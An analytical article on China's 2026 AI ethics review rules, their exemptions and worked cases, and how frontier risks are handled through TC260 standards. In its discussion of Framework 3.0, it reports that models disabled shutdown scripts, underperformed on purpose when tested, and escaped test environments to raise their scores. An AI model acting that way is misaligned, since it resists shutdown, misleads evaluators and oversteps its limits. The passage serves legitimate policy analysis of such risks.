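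The 2023 Ethics Measures only encouraged work towards specialised review centres, while the 2026 text lets ministries and provincial authorities set them up, with full-time staff. Companies without a suitable committee and researchers who don't belong to an institution can now commission a centre. MIIT began a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

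A centre can also carry out expert reconsideration on behalf of the authorities. The draft already allowed this, and the final text sensibly adds that a centre can't do both reviews of the same project. But the final text doesn't stop a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application.

The criteria are more detailed than in 2023. Article 15 now has six headings: human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The draft had five, with no separate heading for privacy. Under controllability, for example, the committee considers whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, whether users can intervene in its basic operation, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies. Under accountability, it looks for logs that would let someone trace a problem through the data, algorithm and model.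 These questions are much better than the single word "controllable" in the 2023 rules, though the rules still don't define what is enough to pass. According to AI Safety in China, two Chinese institutes plan standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills, which may help.

The final measures weaken the review by narrowing the risks that applicants must assess. The draft required them to assess the risks of a technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final Article 12 covers only its expected application. A developer could therefore describe a model's risks in customer service and leave out how a fraudster might use it. A committee can still ask about misuse, but the applicant no longer has to raise it.

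The draft cited only the Science and Technology Progress Law for penalties. The final version adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. SESEC notes that the measures don't create penalties of their own. The added laws will probably matter most when an ethics violation also involves a data or security breach. They may add little when a private company skips its ethics committee without such a breach.

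The list keeps the same three AI items. Under Article 35, the 2023 Ethics Measures still govern anything the 2026 text does not cover. For example, the 2026 text sets a quorum of five for committee meetings but no voting threshold, so the two-thirds rule from 2023 should still apply.

### A public chatbot

A company that wants to build a general chatbot for the public assesses the ethical risks before development and sends the project to its committee or a service centre. The reviewer must also decide whether item 6 applies. A chatbot that answers millions of people's questions about the news could plausibly both mobilise opinion and guide social consciousness, so a cautious reviewer would decide that item 6 applies.

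The company can then try to use Article 26 to skip the panel. Its case is reasonable if the CAC's rules require it to have an ethics review system, but it would be wise to ask the provincial authority first. The exemption would save about a month. That would help, but Xie and Zhao reported in 2023 that even an ordinary algorithm filing usually took two to three months, largely because companies had to correct or add documents.

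Before launch, the company also completes the generative AI filing and a security assessment. Xie and Zhao warn that the police and MIIT have their own security assessments, and that the police use a separate online platform. A company that has satisfied the CAC may therefore still have to submit more paperwork.

If the chatbot is designed as a companion, item 5, on "human–machine fusion", might also apply. Xie, Ren and Zhou explain that since July 2026 separate rules have required companion services to carry out a security assessment at launch and forbidden them to make emotional dependence a goal. Article 26 doesn't name these rules, but a companion chatbot would normally count as generative AI anyway.

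### A model used only inside its developer

If a company keeps a model for its own staff, perhaps to write code or help with research, the generative AI rules don't apply, so Article 26 offers no exemption. A project on the reconsideration list therefore needs the full review by an outside panel.

However, an unreleased model may well not be on the list. Item 6 depends on a system's abilities rather than its release, so a committee could apply it to a powerful language model used only inside the company. But a committee could also reason that a model without public users can't mobilise anyone. Item 7 would apply if the company wanted the model to run dangerous equipment without close human control. A model that only writes code would probably be outside all three items, however capable it was.

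When a company uses an algorithm only internally, the only review is by its own committee or a reviewer it commissions, and only if the company recognises an ethical risk. Ethics review matters most for internal use because the filing rules don't cover it, but this is also where review depends most on the developer.

The company can't avoid filing just by calling a service internal or selling it only to other businesses. According to Xie and Zhao, a model sold to a business can still count as a service to the public if the customer uses it to answer the public's questions.

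### An autonomous system for hospitals

A system that adjusts drug doses without waiting for a doctor's approval fits item 7 well, since it is highly autonomous and a mistake could injure a patient. The developer's committee reviews the project, and the hospital's may too, although the two can agree to recognise each other's results. The lead institution then applies for expert reconsideration. A private company applies to the provincial authority, while a hospital directly under a central government body applies to the ministry in charge.

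The system probably doesn't need filing, because it serves hospital staff and has little to do with public opinion. It also falls outside the three areas Article 26 names. The Chinese wording (等方面, "areas such as") allows for other areas, but a developer would need to point to some other state control that includes ethics.

If the system needs a clinical trial that requires state approval, Gu and colleagues' reasoning about Article 34 suggests that the approval could replace the panel's review. But Article 34 may no longer be available for AI projects, now that Article 26 has its own exemption. If neither exemption applies, the panel must review the system.

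Research with patients also falls under the health ministry's ethics rules. Gu and colleagues expected these to take priority over the general rules where the two differ. The committee would then have to follow the medical rules on matters such as patient consent, and also decide whether a doctor can override the machine in time.

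## What foreign analysts say about frontier AI oversight

China didn't design ethics review or algorithm filing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Several analysts who write for readers abroad have asked whether China could apply its existing rules to the risks these models may pose, including help with biological or cyber attacks and loss of human control. Concordia AI has taken the most interest in ethics review. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have written far more about filing, testing and technical standards, and the evidence so far favours their emphasis.

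### Tools that China could adapt

Concordia AI publishes much of its analysis in English. Ng (2024), speaking for the organisation in the talk *AI Policy in China*, describes it as a "social enterprise" for AI safety and governance. Concordia AI has joined the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee responsible for China's test standard for chatbots. It therefore has a closer view of the rules than most commentators, and some stake in them.

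The first *State of AI Safety in China* report, published in October 2023, argued that China had built powerful regulatory tools that it could use against frontier risks but wasn't using for that purpose. The report referred mainly to the algorithm registry and the security assessments. It also mentioned ethics review, but as a system still under construction.

The 2023 Ethics Measures came out that same month, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a November newsletter issue, examined them more closely. It said ethics review "may develop into an important tool for AI safety and governance", because the measures were detailed enough to help enforcement and few other Chinese rules required a review during research and development. It also said the last item on the reconsideration list, on highly autonomous decision-making, could cover a broad range of AI systems, but that the importance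 of the measures would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced them.

In the same issue, Concordia AI discussed a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, who wanted governments to register models above a certain capability threshold and require outside audits. Concordia AI pointed out that China already had registration and security reviews, but these didn't focus on frontier safety.

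Ng gave an example of how that could change. If regulators began to worry that AI could help someone develop a biological weapon, they could ask developers to test for this and report the result in the self-assessment they already file. This is plausible because the form and the regulator already exist. But it wouldn't cover models that a company never releases, since the filing rules apply only to public services. Ethics review does cover such models. Ng didn't mention it, but a Concordia speaker listed it among China's governance tools in remarks published by the Carnegie Council (not the Carnegie Endowment).

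When the 2026 AI Ethics Measures appeared, AI Safety in China covered them briefly and concluded that further implementation details "will determine the ultimate impact". That judgement is fair but slightly discouraging, because the effect of the rules still depended on what the authorities did next, as it had two and a half years earlier, in 2023.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety and identified 11 key research groups. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the July 2026 edition found that monthly output had grown by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, and that concern had moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. The growth matters for ethics review because a committee can't judge a frontier model without members who know how such models fail. China now has more people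 with that knowledge, although nothing suggests that many of them sit on ethics committees.

### How Chinese rules spread

The Carnegie researchers focus more on how China makes its rules. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" in which journalists, scholars and companies raise ideas, think tanks work on them, and ministries turn some of them into regulation. The rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms choose the news. After academics and journalists documented delivery riders' dangerous working conditions, officials added protections for workers. Companies also have influence. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes", and the CAC used the term in the title of a regulation.

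Sheehan calls reusable tools like the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because each one makes the next regulation easier to write, and officials gain experience as they use them. But Sheehan and Du found that officials don't get the models themselves.

If Sheehan is right about the funnel, concern about biological weapons could enter the rules much as concern about delivery riders' working conditions did. Scientists would raise it, a think tank would propose a test, and a ministry would add the test to a procedure it already runs, which could equally be ethics review or algorithm filing.

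Sheehan's 2023 paper came out three months before the 2023 Ethics Measures, so it couldn't assess them. It lists the 2022 opinions on science ethics in a table of important AI policies, and it suggests that MOST might gain influence as regulators turned to the research behind AI products. This was partly right, because the measures extended regulation to research, but MIIT then took the lead on AI ethics. MOST had once been much stronger. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper, MOST coordinated the 2017 national AI plan, when the CAC had only a marginal role.

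*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically and economically secure and favour growth when they don't. The exemption in Article 26 of the 2026 AI Ethics Measures, which MIIT presents as relief for companies, looks like a product of a growth phase. A more confident leadership might enforce the same text more strictly.

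Carnegie's more recent work hardly mentions ethics review. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, sums up the Chinese system as mandatory registration and testing of models, plus technical standards. He says regulators first used these tools to control online information and later applied them to content labels, companion chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). He doesn't mention ethics committees, although MIIT had announced its AI ethics rules less than four months earlier. The article is short, so the omission isn't conclusive, but Sheehan was telling American readers which parts of Chinese regulation they could learn from, and he evidently didn't think ethics review was among the main ones.

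DigiChina and China Law Translate have translated the filing rules into English, and CSET has translated the 2023 Ethics Measures. Readers who don't know Chinese can use these translations to check, for example, which of the CAC's rules mention ethics review. The translations are enough to correct some common exaggerations about Chinese AI law, but they can't show how a committee or a regulator applies the rules.

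### What an ethics committee could catch

If a Chinese laboratory plans to train a model that is unusually good at biology, ethics review can stop the project before training starts, but algorithm filing cannot. Ethics review also applies even if the laboratory never releases the model. Someone designing frontier oversight from scratch would want both features.

Nothing in the rules directs the committee's attention to the danger. The reconsideration list has no threshold for a model's capability or computing power, and no item on weapons or loss of human control. Applicants need only assess a system's expected use, so the laboratory could describe its model as a drug discovery tool and never mention pathogens. Unless a committee member raised the subject, the project would probably not reach an outside panel.

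Concordia's broad reading of the item on autonomous systems would extend oversight a little. That item covers settings with risks to health or 安全, a word that can mean "security" as well as "safety", as Sheehan notes when discussing the registry. A committee could reasonably apply it to an AI agent with access to outside computer networks, since the agent might break into them. But the committee would have to want to read the item broadly, and the developer chooses the committee. The biology model would still not be covered, because it answers questions and doesn't make decisions.

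According to Ng, two drafts of a national AI law by Chinese experts, one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had special requirements for AI systems above a size threshold. A third group, at Nanjing University, published a shorter draft in April 2026. AI Safety in China reports that this draft defines high-risk activities by their field of use and by abilities such as "social mobilization", much as the reconsideration list does. None of these drafts looks close to becoming law. Also in April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a single AI law, partly because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

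The ministries can, however, change the reconsideration list themselves without a new law. Adding general-purpose models above a stated level of capability or computing power would send the largest training projects to an outside panel. This is the best argument for Concordia's original optimism. The change would turn ethics review into something close to a licence for frontier training, which may be why a government that wants rapid growth in AI hasn't made it.

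Even then, the panel would be judging a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, and developers are often unsure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The review would also need tests during and after training. The current rules require a new review if the risks change significantly, but a developer that doesn't look for dangerous abilities might never notice such a change.

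### Little evidence from practice

It is hard to tell whether ethics committees do much about AI. Concordia's newsletters of November 2023 and spring 2026 don't give the number of AI ethics committees or any example of a project that a committee stopped or a company that the authorities punished. Neither do Carnegie's articles of October 2025 and July 2026 on Chinese AI safety. Zhou and colleagues (2024) still give the best account of early practice.

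Institutions don't have to publish their ethics committees' decisions, so outsiders would struggle to tell a strict review system from an inactive one. This may be partly why foreign analysts write more about algorithm filing, whose results they can see in the lists the CAC publishes.

The pilot programme that MIIT began in May 2026 could produce better evidence if the ministry publishes what the reviewers found and which projects they changed. The planned standards may matter more. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, are preparing them. According to AI Safety in China, their work is likely to fill in much of the operational detail.

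CAICT may also set up a review centre. It has relevant experience from a project it began with an industry association in 2023 on aligning AI with human values, which included plans for tools to evaluate models. A CAICT centre would review projects under standards CAICT helped write. Its reviews could be more consistent than those of hundreds of company committees, but any gap in the standards would also be a gap in the reviews.

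Ethics review will probably remain marginal for frontier AI if the standards cover only fairness, privacy and consent. It will become much more useful, without any change in the law, if they also direct reviewers to ask about weapons, deception and loss of control.

### Frontier risks in technical standards

Separately, the CAC guides TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which deals directly with frontier risks and pairs types of risk with technical and administrative remedies. The first version, published in September 2024, already included some frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

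The second version, a year later, went further. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), it covered the danger of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its suggestions included keeping sensitive material out of training data and building "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer considered the document mainly a guide for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, and only secondarily diplomacy. If they are right, it is decent evidence of what Chinese experts actually worry about. Their article doesn't discuss ethics committees either. The closest it comes is a remark about new "scientific ethics risks" in biology and genetics.

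TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In it, the committee warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might advance faster than people can predict or control. It also describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to improve their scores.

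This is much closer to the frontier safety debate than anything on the reconsideration list. TC260 also grades risks partly by how intelligent a system is, along with its use and scale, so it has at least a rough measure of capability. It also includes safety guidelines for model research and development, which the CAC's filing rules largely don't cover.

Framework 2.0 wasn't binding, and TC260 presents version 3.0 as a way to build consensus on good practice. But these documents can lead to firmer rules quite quickly. Four months after the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 security threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them planned for the next year or two.

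Sheehan and Singer explain that this approach is appealing because experts from companies and research institutes can write standards together and revise them often, which lets the government reduce risks without heavy new regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly argues that the CAC has kept its influence through TC260 while avoiding a rush of new binding rules. China therefore seems to be handling frontier risks mainly through standards, with ethics review in a minor role.

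So far, though, TC260 has done more to describe these risks than to make companies test for them. In its February 2024 document on generative AI, it advised providers to watch for deception, self-replication and misuse in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Ng noted that the document gave no concrete tests for these long-term risks, and that the first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, left them out. Under the final standard, a company can still test for all 31 listed risks without checking whether its model could help design a pathogen.

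Official advisers also disagree about how urgent the problem is. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Opinion may have shifted since then, as *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

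Two days later Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI and tighter export controls on China. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found a more mixed reaction in Chinese technology and policy circles. Most were sceptical of a slowdown, but some influential policy figures told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. These conversations suggest that stricter rules on frontier AI would have some support inside China, though they are weak evidence of what the government will do.

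If such rules were introduced, ethics committees could help apply them. The 2023 Ethics Measures already direct committees to check that algorithms meet "relevant national requirements", which would presumably include a binding standard on dangerous capabilities. Committees would then have to ask about those capabilities before training began, even for models a company did not plan to release.
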